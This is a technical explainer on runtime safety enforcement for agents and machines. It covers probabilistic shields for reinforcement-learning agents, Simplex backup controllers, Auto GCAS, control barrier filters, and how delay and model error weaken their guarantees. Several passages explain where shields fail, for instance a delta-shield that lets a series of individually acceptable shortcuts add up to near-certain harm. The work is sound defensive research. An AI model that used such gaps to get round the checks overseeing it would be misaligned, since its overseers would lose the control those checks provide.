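### Accepting a small risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. If a drone has a tiny chance of crashing on every route, the shield blocks all of its actions. A more practical rule would limit the probability of harm over the whole episode to a threshold ν.

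The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in each state leads to next states with fixed probabilities. From an MDP, standard algorithms can calculate m(s), the lowest probability of eventual harm that any policy can achieve from state s, and r(s, a), the lowest probability achievable after taking action a in s.

A common design, the delta-shield, compares these two numbers. It allows an action if

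δ · r(s, a) ≤ m(s),

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry at most twice the lowest achievable risk. The online shields of Könighofer and colleagues use the same formula over a limited number of steps.

The formula is applied to each action separately, but the risks add up. Heck and colleagues give an example that amounts to a three-stage journey. In each of the first two stages, the agent can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% chance of harm. The last stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk, so m(s) is 0.1 throughout. If the agent takes one shortcut and then the safest route, its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Half of that is 0.095, which is below 0.1, so a delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both shortcuts. An agent that takes both comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds a limit of 0.2.

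With 20 shortcuts instead of two, the probability rises to 89%, and each one still passes the test. A stricter δ doesn't solve the problem unless it is exactly 1, which permits only the safest actions. For any lower value, some risky shortcuts still pass, and a long enough series of them brings the total probability close to certainty.

The formula can also be too strict. If the agent can avoid harm completely, m(s) is zero and the shield allows no risk. Heck and colleagues therefore tried a variant that replaced the factor with a fixed margin. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, the variant blocked none of the agent's actions, and the probability of harm was 47.9%.

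### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

For rules that tolerate no risk, the classical shield is both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can be both when the rule allows some risk.

A very small MDP is enough for the proof. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a green button, which is harmless, and a red button, which always causes harm. The threshold ν is 0.5.

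| Button in room 1 | Button in room 2 | Probability of harm | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 0 | Yes |
| Red | Green | 0.5 | Yes |
| Green | Red | 0.5 | Yes |
| Red | Red | 1 | No |

A fully permissive shield must leave every safe policy unchanged. It must therefore allow red in room 1, because the agent may be following the policy in the second row, and red in room 2, because the agent may be following the policy in the third. But then it also allows an agent to press red in both rooms, which makes harm certain. If the shield blocks red in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

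Memory doesn't help, because the agent reaches each room in only one way, so its history doesn't show what it would have done in the other room. A bound on probability concerns all possible runs together, so it fails Schneider's condition that a rule must classify each run on its own. A zero-tolerance rule avoids this problem because any single harmful run violates the rule.

The theorem covers every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. For a threshold of 0.1, suppose the agent reaches the coin toss with probability 0.1, comes to harm immediately with probability 0.05, and otherwise finishes safely. Red in one room then gives a total risk of exactly 0.1, and red in both gives 0.15.

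### Shields that give up some permissiveness

Designers can still build safe shields if they accept that the shields will block some safe policies, and they can choose which policies to favour. In the example, a shield could allow red in room 1 and block it in room 2, or the reverse. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because allowing any further policy would make it unsafe.

They suggest basing it on what the agent tries to do. The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's earlier choices, adding one at a time. After each addition, it calculates the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause under the enlarged shield, and discards the addition if that probability exceeds the threshold. With the two rooms, the shield allows whichever red button comes first in the log and keeps the other blocked.

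The shield can also add allowed choices while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. Suppose it could add them during an episode, and a coin flip put the agent in room 1. If the agent asked for red, the shield would add that choice because it is safe on its own. If the coin had put the agent in room 2, the shield would have added red there for the same reason. The agent would then press red after either result, so harm would be certain.

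In a drone delivery task with a threshold of 0.2 on the probability of harm, the classical shield allowed 21% of a reward-seeking agent's choices. The shield built from a log allowed 66%, with a harm probability of 0.2. The version that grew between episodes allowed 54%, with a harm probability of 0.16. It handled 700 to 1,800 queries per second across the four test environments, somewhat fewer than the classical shield, and used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory. A query took less than 1.5 milliseconds on average.

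### Dividing a risk budget in advance

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that their shield keeps the probability of harm within the threshold, and that an agent using it can still achieve close to the highest reward available to any safe policy.

Their shield gives the agent a risk budget q, which starts at the threshold. Along with each action, the agent must state a budget α(s′) for every possible next state s′. These budgets have to meet two conditions. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget:

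Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q.

Each α(s′) must also be at least β(s′), an upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from s′. Otherwise the agent could promise a level of safety that no policy can achieve. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so its estimate can be too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that bounds the risk from above as well as below.

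We can prove by induction on the number of steps that the risk is at most the budget. With no steps left, this holds because a harmful state must have a budget of 1. The risk over n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step risks from the next states. If the claim holds for n steps, this is at most the average of those states' budgets, which the first condition limits to q.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and divides it between the rooms before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, which permits red only in room 1, or do the reverse. It can also assign 0.5 to each and press red with probability 0.5 in whichever room it reaches. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would exceed 0.5.

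If β is exact, the policy that earns the most reward under the shield also earns the most of any safe policy. If β is an estimate, the reward approaches that optimum as the estimate improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for constrained learning. They learned somewhat more slowly than agents without a safety constraint, and much more slowly in a task where the direct route led through lava. Some slowdown is expected because the budgets give the agent more states and actions to explore.

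The two theorems are compatible because the shields receive different information. The shields that Heck and colleagues study receive the history and the agent's current choice, which in room 1 do not reveal what the agent would do in room 2. The budget shield receives that information because the agent committed before the coin toss. The theorems also use different standards of permissiveness. Heck and colleagues ask whether every safe policy can pass through one shield unchanged, whereas Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ask whether an agent that learns to use the shield can find a policy with nearly the best reward.

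This makes the budget shield harder to add to an existing agent, because an agent trained without it outputs actions but no budgets. To supply the budgets, an engineer would have to analyse the agent's policy to calculate how much risk its future behaviour carries from every possible next state. A classical shield can treat the agent as a black box and doesn't need this analysis.

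## Safety filters and backup controllers for machines in motion

A shield works from a finite list of states, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. Engineers therefore describe the car with equations of motion and use them to check its commands. A backup controller takes over when the main controller is about to take the car out of the safe region. A safety filter changes the main controller's command just enough to keep the car inside that region.

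The safe set, like a shield's winning region, contains only the states from which the machine can still avoid harm forever. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but is already outside the safe set.

Suppose a car travels at v metres per second towards a pedestrian crossing that is d metres away and can brake at b metres per second squared. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it is safe as long as d ≥ v²/(2b). At 10 m/s (36 km/h) with b = 5, it needs 10 metres.

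### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s and has four parts:

- The main controller does the actual job. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove it safe.
- The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance. The car's backup controller brakes to a stop.
- The monitor predicts where the main controller's command will take the machine.
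- The switch passes on either the main controller's command or the backup controller's.

The switch must hand control to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) let the main controller stay in charge for another decision period only if every state the machine could reach during that period is safe and the backup controller could recover from every state the machine could be in at the end.

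Suppose the car is 10.4 metres from the crossing at 10 m/s, and the main controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². The car could still stop in time if it braked now. But after accelerating for one 50-millisecond period, it would be 9.90 metres away and need 10.20 metres to stop, so the switch has to apply the brakes now.

The designer also has to decide when the switch should return control to the main controller. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. This chattering wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. Designers usually prevent it by keeping the backup controller active until the machine is well inside the safe region.

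Machines with several controllers may need several switches that act together. Phan and colleagues describe a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the backup mission planner sends it back to the last charging station. The rover's navigation software must then switch to its own backup, because only the backup navigator guarantees that the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out.

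### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex system for fighter aircraft, with the pilot as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

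The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would enter a safety buffer around the terrain, the system starts the recovery. The F-16 always recovers by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5g. A single fixed manoeuvre is easy to verify and quick to simulate, and pilots already know this one from training.

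Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Collision prevention comes last because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

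The first two priorities limit the guarantee. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Even so, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, which make up three quarters of all F-16 deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

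### Black-box Simplex

An ordinary Simplex system needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. For complicated machines this can be as hard as verifying the main controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan at runtime. Their system always stores one plan that it has already checked, and repeats these steps:

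1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with this command and should end in a permanently safe state, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored plan remains.
4. The machine executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan.

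The safety proof is by induction and assumes that the first stored plan is safe. After the machine executes one command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe from the new state, and only another safe plan can replace it. The machine therefore stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense.

This design also keeps the machine safe when checks are slow. If the simulation doesn't finish in time, the machine follows the stored plan and makes less progress on its task. When the main controller proposes only recoverable commands, and the planner and the check never miss a safe plan, the machine executes every command unchanged.

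Mehmood and colleagues simulated robots crossing a circle to the opposite side. For seven robots with uncertain positions or disturbed motion, a check took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with a control step of 300 milliseconds. In a run with 12 robots and exact positions, the decision module rejected ten plans. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

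A second test used simulated F-16s with neural networks as the backup controller. On their own, the networks let two of three aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With black-box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, and in a scenario with 15 aircraft the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet.

The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. At that rate, a single processor simulating all 15 aircraft in turn could get only about seven seconds ahead per decision. The aircraft needed nearly two minutes to cross the circle, so a real-time version would probably need parallel processors or faster code.

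### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely. A safety filter can intervene earlier and more gently. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or positive exactly when the state is in the safe set. For the car, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

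h = d − v²/(2b).

The filter allows h to shrink, but only slowly when little is left. In symbols, the rate of change of h must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If the condition always holds, h is at least h(0)·e^(−αt) at time t. It therefore never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

Among the commands u that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's command u_des. It solves this problem in every control period:

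minimise (u − u_des)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h and the limits of the brakes and engine.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Computers solve small ones quickly. With several motors or steering inputs, u is a list of numbers and the objective is the squared distance between the two lists.

The car has only one command, its acceleration u, so the solution fits in one line. The distance d falls at rate v, and v²/(2b) grows at rate v·u/b. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − v·u/b, and the condition becomes

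u ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1).

The filter sends the smaller of this limit and the main controller's command. The table shows what the filter sends when α = 0.5 per second and the main controller's command is an acceleration of 1 m/s². In each row the car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s².

| Distance to crossing | h | Highest allowed acceleration | Filter's command | Simplex command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
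| 40 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 | 1 m/s² |
| 22 m | 12 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 14 m | 4 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter brakes gradually, whereas the Simplex switch goes straight from acceleration to full braking. The drawback is that the filter slows the car while it still has more distance than it needs to stop. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

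The function h has to include the speed. If h were just d, its rate of change would be −v regardless of the command, so the filter could not use the condition to choose a command. For more complicated machines, finding a valid h is the hardest part of the design.

Wabersich and colleagues construct the function h from a safe set that engineers have already computed. The function equals 1 at the centre of the set, falls to 0 at the edge, and is negative outside. The method requires linear equations of motion and a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes. For a simulated chain of five pendulums, an approximate set took about a second to compute, while a classical algorithm for the exact set had not finished after 24 hours.

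Because a computer holds each command for a whole control period, their filter uses a step-by-step condition:

h(next) ≥ (1 − s)·h(now).

With s = 0.05, the margin may shrink by at most 5% per step. With s = 1, the filter intervenes only when the next state would otherwise be outside the set.

### Measured times

| Check | Control period | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter on a motor drive, solved in advance (Wabersich and colleagues) | 150 µs | 14.5 to 23.7 µs on average, 28.04 µs at worst |
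| Barrier filter for the simulated pendulums, solved online (Wabersich and colleagues) | 100 ms | 3.4 ms on average |
| Barrier filter for simulated car steering, solved online (Wabersich and colleagues) | 50 ms | 5.95 ms |
| Learned approximation for the same car (Wabersich and colleagues) | 50 ms | 5.47 ms |
| Black-box Simplex for seven simulated robots (Mehmood and colleagues) | 300 ms | 1.5 to 2 ms |

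Of these figures, only the motor drive's worst case is a guaranteed upper bound. It leaves about 122 microseconds of each period for reading sensors and driving the motor.

The learned approximation replaces the exact h with a neural network. The network has a more predictable running time than an iterative solver and can evaluate many candidate commands at once. Per candidate, it was 128 times faster than the exact calculation, but the filter tried 128 candidates in each step, so the whole step was only 8% faster.

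The approximation also loses the exact filter's formal guarantee that the car never leaves the safe set. If the network's error has a known bound, the car is guaranteed only to settle in or near the set, with the bound determining how near. A car that must stay in its lane could therefore cross the line slightly.

### Comparing the methods

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares switching and barrier filters with two other methods. Blending mixes the commands of the main and backup controllers, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. Online reachability calculates all the states the machine could soon reach, repeating this in every control period, and switches to the backup if any of them is unsafe or beyond recovery.

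| Method | Strength of guarantee | Conservatism | Running cost | Effort of certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching (Simplex) | Strong where the backup controller provably recovers | High if engineers can certify only a small recoverable region | Low with a precomputed region | Backup controller, recoverable region and switch |
| Barrier filter | Strong while the program has a solution | Small corrections, but cautious margins can restrict the machine | One optimisation per period, hard to bound for many nonlinear machines | High, because a valid h is hard to find |
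| Blending | Strong only if engineers can prove the mixture safe | The backup may step in earlier than necessary | Adjustable | High |
| Online reachability | A new proof for each situation | Low at first, but approximation errors build up over time | High for nonlinear machines | Must include proof that the calculation finishes in time |

Blending is hard to certify because a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the main controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight into it.

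Jäger and colleagues favour switching for machines with limited computing power, and their own design is a Simplex system. Some of their objections to the alternatives depend on the machine. They warn that barrier filters may lack a reliable time bound, but the motor drive's filter has one because the drive's equations are linear and its engineers solved the program in advance. Online reachability was quick for the seven robots, whose equations are also linear.

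The sources also disagree about which design causes chattering. Jäger and colleagues attribute it to barrier filters, whose constraints can switch on and off near the edge of the safe set, while Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to Simplex switches and recommend barrier filters as the smoother option. Either design can chatter if it acts only at the edge. A smaller s reduces chattering in the filter, and delaying the return to the main controller reduces it in the switch.

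Certification currently favours switching to a backup controller. ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance of unmanned aircraft followed the Simplex architecture, and a second version made it possible to use other filters.

### What the guarantees rest on

All these guarantees depend on the model being accurate. Suppose the road to the crossing is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², not the 5 m/s² the model assumes. If the filter or switch starts braking when the car is 10 metres away and moving at 10 m/s, the car reaches the crossing at about 6.3 m/s.

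Jäger and colleagues faced this problem with a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They computed in advance the states from which its backup controllers could recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller setting. At runtime, the decision module predicted the robot's state one control step ahead and checked whether it was one of these recoverable states. In 4,000 simulated runs with deliberate steering faults, the robot never left the one-metre margin.

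The simulation and the proof used the same equations, which left out effects such as wheel slip and slow actuators. On the real robot, the same one-step check allowed deviations of up to 11.44 metres. A ten-step prediction still allowed three violations. With 15 steps, the robot stayed within 0.68 metres of the path, though the backup controller also took over sooner. The longer prediction is a margin the team found by experiment, so the original proof does not cover it.

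The check fit within the 50-millisecond control period, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most over 81,749 decisions on the real robot.

Engineers can allow for disturbances if they know how large they can be. If a downhill slope can reduce the car's braking by up to 0.5 m/s², they can assume braking of 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, which raises the stopping distance from 10 metres to 11.1. Hobbs and colleagues describe barrier filters that require the safety condition to hold for every disturbance in a given range. When the range is a box or another shape with flat sides, the filter only has to check its corners. The guarantee no longer holds if the slope is steeper than the engineers assumed.

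The sensors must also be accurate. If the car's distance reading is a metre too long, the car may stop a metre past the line. A faulty sensor can also make the safety system itself dangerous. If an aircraft's navigation unit reported up as down, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore continuously checks its inputs and stays inactive if a check fails.

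Finally, a barrier filter needs a program that always has a solution. The car's program has one because full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero. But suppose a lorry follows closely, so a second rule forbids braking harder than 3 m/s². At 14 metres from the crossing, the first rule requires at least 4 m/s², so no command satisfies both. Engineers can prevent such conflicts by computing one safe set for all the rules together. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a backup controller for when the solver finds no solution.

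## How delay weakens a guarantee or forces the agent to slow down

The calculations for shields and filters so far assume that a check receives the machine's current state and its result takes effect immediately. Engineers can allow for a car's reaction delay by lowering its speed or making it brake earlier. If they ignore the delay, the proof no longer applies to the real car.

### The top safe speed

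Suppose a car can see d metres ahead, brakes at b metres per second squared, and takes t seconds to react to an obstacle. At speed v, it covers vt metres before the brakes act and then needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. It stops in time only if

vt + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

Multiplying by 2b gives v² + 2btv − 2bd ≤ 0. The highest speed that satisfies this is the positive root of the quadratic:

v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt.

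The table uses d = 50 metres and b = 8 m/s².

| Reaction delay | Top safe speed | Distance covered before braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 28.3 m/s (102 km/h) | 0 m |
| 0.1 s | 27.5 m/s (99 km/h) | 2.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 24.6 m/s (88 km/h) | 12.3 m |
| 1 s | 21.4 m/s (77 km/h) | 21.4 m |
| 2 s | 16.5 m/s (59 km/h) | 33.0 m |

When the delay is short, each extra tenth of a second lowers the top speed by about b/10, here 0.8 m/s or 3 km/h. When the delay is very long, the car covers nearly all the distance before it brakes, so the top speed approaches d/t and better brakes make little difference.

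The barrier filter for the simulated car took 5.95 milliseconds, which would lower the top speed by only 0.05 m/s. The slower of the two checks on the GPT-5.5 agent took 1.57 seconds. If the car's check took that long, its top speed would be at most 18.4 m/s (66 km/h), even if its sensors and brakes responded instantly.

Delay reduces a car's top safe speed by a larger percentage when the car can't see far. If a parked van limits the view to 10 metres, a half-second delay lowers that speed from 12.6 to 9.3 m/s, a loss of 27%. With a 50-metre view, the loss is 13%.

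### Shields that work with old observations

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) adapts shields to agents whose observations arrive late. If the delay is k steps, the shield has to approve an action for the present state when it has received the state from k steps ago but not the results of the k actions the agent has taken since.

The shield has to store these actions. For example, a robot on a walkway three tiles wide must step left or right on every move. The latest observation is one step old and shows the robot on the middle tile. The robot has since moved to the left or right edge and must now step back to the middle. Without a record of the last action, the shield can't determine which edge the robot is on, so it can't approve either step. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work,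 gives an abstract example with the same structure.

The shield has no record of what other people have done since the last observation, so it must account for everything they could have done. In the driving model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a pedestrian can move one metre in each half-second step, so after three steps the pedestrian could be up to three metres from the last observed position. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached.

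The obvious way to compute such a shield is to turn the problem into a game without delay. Each state of the new game consists of an observed state and the k actions taken since, so the number of states grows exponentially with k. One of the driving models has about 1.15 million combinations of distances and speeds for two cars, and the shielded car can accelerate, brake or coast. The new game has 31 million states with a delay of three steps and 68 billion with a delay of ten. Shorter time steps make this worse, because halving the length of a step doubles the number of steps in the same delay.

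Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an incremental algorithm from earlier work on games with delay:

1. Solve the game without delay.
2. Increase the delay by one step. For each observed state and each sequence of later actions, find all the states that the first of those actions could have led to. Allow a new action only if the solution for the previous delay allows it in all of them.
3. Remove the states in which no action is left, and block the actions that lead to them.
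4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the delay is k steps.

Step 2 works because each state it finds is one step more recent than the observation, so the solution for the shorter delay applies to it. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) notes that a controller that can stay safe with a long delay can also do so with a shorter one. It could ignore the newer information. A state that is hopeless with a delay of one step is therefore hopeless with any longer delay, so step 3 saves work by never examining it again.

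In practice this is much faster than the direct method, but the worst case is still exponential. Cano Córdoba's thesis shows that the time grows linearly with the number of states and exponentially with the number of stored actions. A shield can store fewer actions than the delay requires, which takes less computation, but it must then keep the agent further from danger. If the delay is k steps and the shield stores only m actions, every state it accepts must be at least k − m + 1 steps from the edge of the winning region.

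Some machines can stay safe however long the delay is, as a parked car that never has to move trivially does. Fränzle and colleagues prove that deciding whether a controller can do this in a given safety game is PSPACE-complete. They also show that random choices can help a delayed controller, although such choices did not help Ray's gates. The environment can't observe actions that the controller has chosen but not yet carried out, so randomness makes them harder to exploit. In some games that no fixed strategy wins, a random strategy wins with probability 1. In others, it can win only with a lower probability, so the delay turns an absolute guarantee into a statistical one.

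Delay can also affect the action itself. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) studies games in continuous time in which an action takes effect a known time after the controller schedules it. In its example, a piston has to kick a passing box, so the controller must schedule the kick before the box arrives.

### Tests in a driving simulator and a grid world

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a driving program they had made more reckless. In one scenario, the car approached a junction without traffic lights while another car came from the side. In the other, pedestrians could walk towards the car at a crossing.

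With longer delays, the shields made the car brake earlier and intervened for longer in total. They also switched on and off several times during a single approach. They braked for the worst the other car could have done since the last observation, then released the brakes when the next observation showed that the other car hadn't done it.

A separate test measured the effect on the agent's task. A robot collected treasures in a grid world while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. Each score is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

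| Delay in steps | Time to compute the junction shield | Time to compute the pedestrian shield | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 13 s | 9 s | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 48 s | 34 s | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 167 s | 119 s | 26.8 | 122.0 |

In the driving scenarios, a step is half a second. After the first step of delay, each additional step multiplied the time needed to compute the shield by about 3.5, roughly as expected with three possible actions. If this growth continued, a shield for a three-second delay at the junction would take about two hours to compute. Engineers could accept that, since the computation happens before the car drives.

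The loss of performance is harder to avoid. The robot collected 37% fewer treasures with a delay of three steps than with none, and more than half of that loss came with the first step of delay. The shield has to keep the robot further from the child's last known position when observations are older.

The shields prevented every collision in the driving tests, but the proof didn't always apply. The junction model rounds distances to 2 metres and speeds to 1 m/s. To compensate, the researchers overestimated the car's acceleration and underestimated its braking. Even so, in the pedestrian scenario the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no allowed action. Cano Córdoba attributes this to rounding errors and notes that the shield's behaviour is undefined when the world doesn't match the model.

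### Safety margins for continuous filters

For a safety filter, engineers allow for delay by shrinking the safe region. Malik (2026), in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, gives a simple bound. If the state can change by at most v_max per second, and the barrier function h by at most L per unit of change in the state, then an observation that is Δt seconds old puts h wrong by at most

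L · v_max · Δt.

The filter can subtract this amount from h and then proceed as usual. Doubling the delay doubles the margin.

The car in the previous section could brake at 5 m/s² and needed 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and h was the distance left over. Suppose the filter's information is 0.1 seconds old. If the car was moving at constant speed, h has since shrunk by 1 metre. If it was accelerating at 2 m/s², h has shrunk by 1.4 metres, because the car has also gained speed and needs more distance to stop. The filter therefore has to start full braking at 11.4 metres instead of 10, unless it can rule out acceleration.

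A similar problem arises even when the information is fresh. A digital filter computes a command, holds it for one period and then computes the next, so the machine can leave the safe region between two samples and return before the second. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, add a correction for this. If h′ is the current rate of change of h, and M is the largest size its second derivative can reach during the period Δt, then

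h(next) ≥ h(now) + Δt · h′ − ½M(Δt)².

An ordinary filter ignores the last term. The corrected filter compensates by requiring h′ to be ½MΔt higher. This also keeps h at or above zero between samples, because the lower bound on h is a downward-opening parabola. If such a parabola is at least zero at both ends of the period, it is at least zero in between.

The correction is small when samples are frequent. If the car's maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², M is 2.8, so with a 50-millisecond period the filter requires h′ to be 0.07 m/s higher. At 10 m/s, this lowers the permitted acceleration by 0.035 m/s². With a half-second period, both figures are ten times as large.

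Liu and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot that had five seconds to drive around a circular obstacle to a target behind it. The robot received a new command every 0.1 seconds and started at one of four angles to the obstacle.

| Filter | Facing the obstacle, or 15° off | 30° or 90° off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Robot crosses the edge of the obstacle | No collision reported |
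| With the correction | No collision, but no command meets all the conditions | No collision, but no command meets all the conditions |
| With the correction, relaxed | Robot reaches the target safely | Robot reaches the target safely |

The strict filter applies the correction to the safety condition and the condition for reaching the target on time. The safety condition became too strict when the robot started facing the obstacle or 15° off, and the target condition became too strict when it started 30° or 90° off. The relaxed filter lets the barrier function for either condition shrink faster when necessary, as long as it is at least zero at the next sample. The robot can then move somewhat less cautiously near the obstacle and keep the guarantee, provided the filter allows for the error in estimating M from a few points in each period.

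These corrections require engineers to know the delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) considers machines whose commands take effect after an unknown number of steps. A filter that predicts only one step ahead is useless for these machines, because the command it is choosing can't affect the next state. The paper's filter predicts the state several steps ahead. In a simulation with a delay of one step, position and speed stayed within their limits when the prediction extended further than the delay, so engineers need to know only an upper limit on the delay. The evidence comes from simulations, though, and the prediction assumes that the command stays the same, while the real commands change at every step.

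### Allowing for the filter's own computing time

The filter also causes delay, because the machine keeps moving under the old command while the filter solves an optimisation problem. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that accounts for this delay and starts a computation only when it needs a new command.

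Their method tracks a command's slack, the margin by which it satisfies the barrier condition. Negative slack means the command violates the condition. Suppose the slack can fall by at most g per second, and computing a new command takes at most T seconds. The old command stays in force during the computation, so the filter must start computing while that command's slack is at least gT.

The new command loses slack too. The filter computes it for the state at the start, and by the time it takes effect, its slack may have fallen by gT. It then needs another gT to last through the next computation, and a small reserve κ so that the filter can start that computation in time. The slack σ that the filter demands of each new command must therefore satisfy

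2gT + κ < σ < σ_max,

where σ_max is the largest slack that the machine can achieve everywhere in the safe region. It depends on the strength of the engines and the size of the disturbances.

Ogri and colleagues simulated a spacecraft approaching a target for 120 seconds, with T = 0.05 seconds. Their values were g = 0.134, κ = 0.001 and σ_max = 0.0163, so σ had to lie between 0.0144 and 0.0163, and they chose 0.0153. With these values, the two limits meet when T is about 0.057 seconds. If the bound on the computing time were 15% higher, no σ would work and the guarantee would be lost.

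| Filter | Computations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Spacecraft leaves the safe region |
| Every 0.05 s, without extra slack | 2,401 | Stays in the safe region, but briefly violates the barrier condition |
| Every 0.05 s, with extra slack | 2,401 | Meets the condition throughout |
| Only when needed, with extra slack | 142 | Meets the condition throughout |

The last filter starts a computation when the slack is running low or when the held command differs too much from the main controller's command. Safety was the reason for only 4 of the 142 computations. The 94% reduction comes from one simulated approach, and Ogri and colleagues note that it depends on the path, the disturbances and the settings.

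Computing less often frees the processor for other work, but it doesn't make the machine react faster, because each computation can still take up to T seconds. If the solver finishes early, the filter holds the new command until T seconds have passed, so that the delay is always the same.

### When a check takes too long

All of these methods need an upper bound on the delay. Suppose engineers allow for a reaction delay of 0.1 seconds and let the car drive at 27.5 m/s. If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead and one slow check increases the delay to 0.5 seconds, the car hits it at 13.3 m/s (48 km/h).

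A slow check can also delay other software on the same processor. De Niza and colleagues describe systems in which each program runs once per period and programs with shorter periods take priority. A classical test for whether all of them will meet their deadlines divides each program's worst-case execution time by its period and adds up the results. If the total is at most 0.69, every program finishes before its next period begins.

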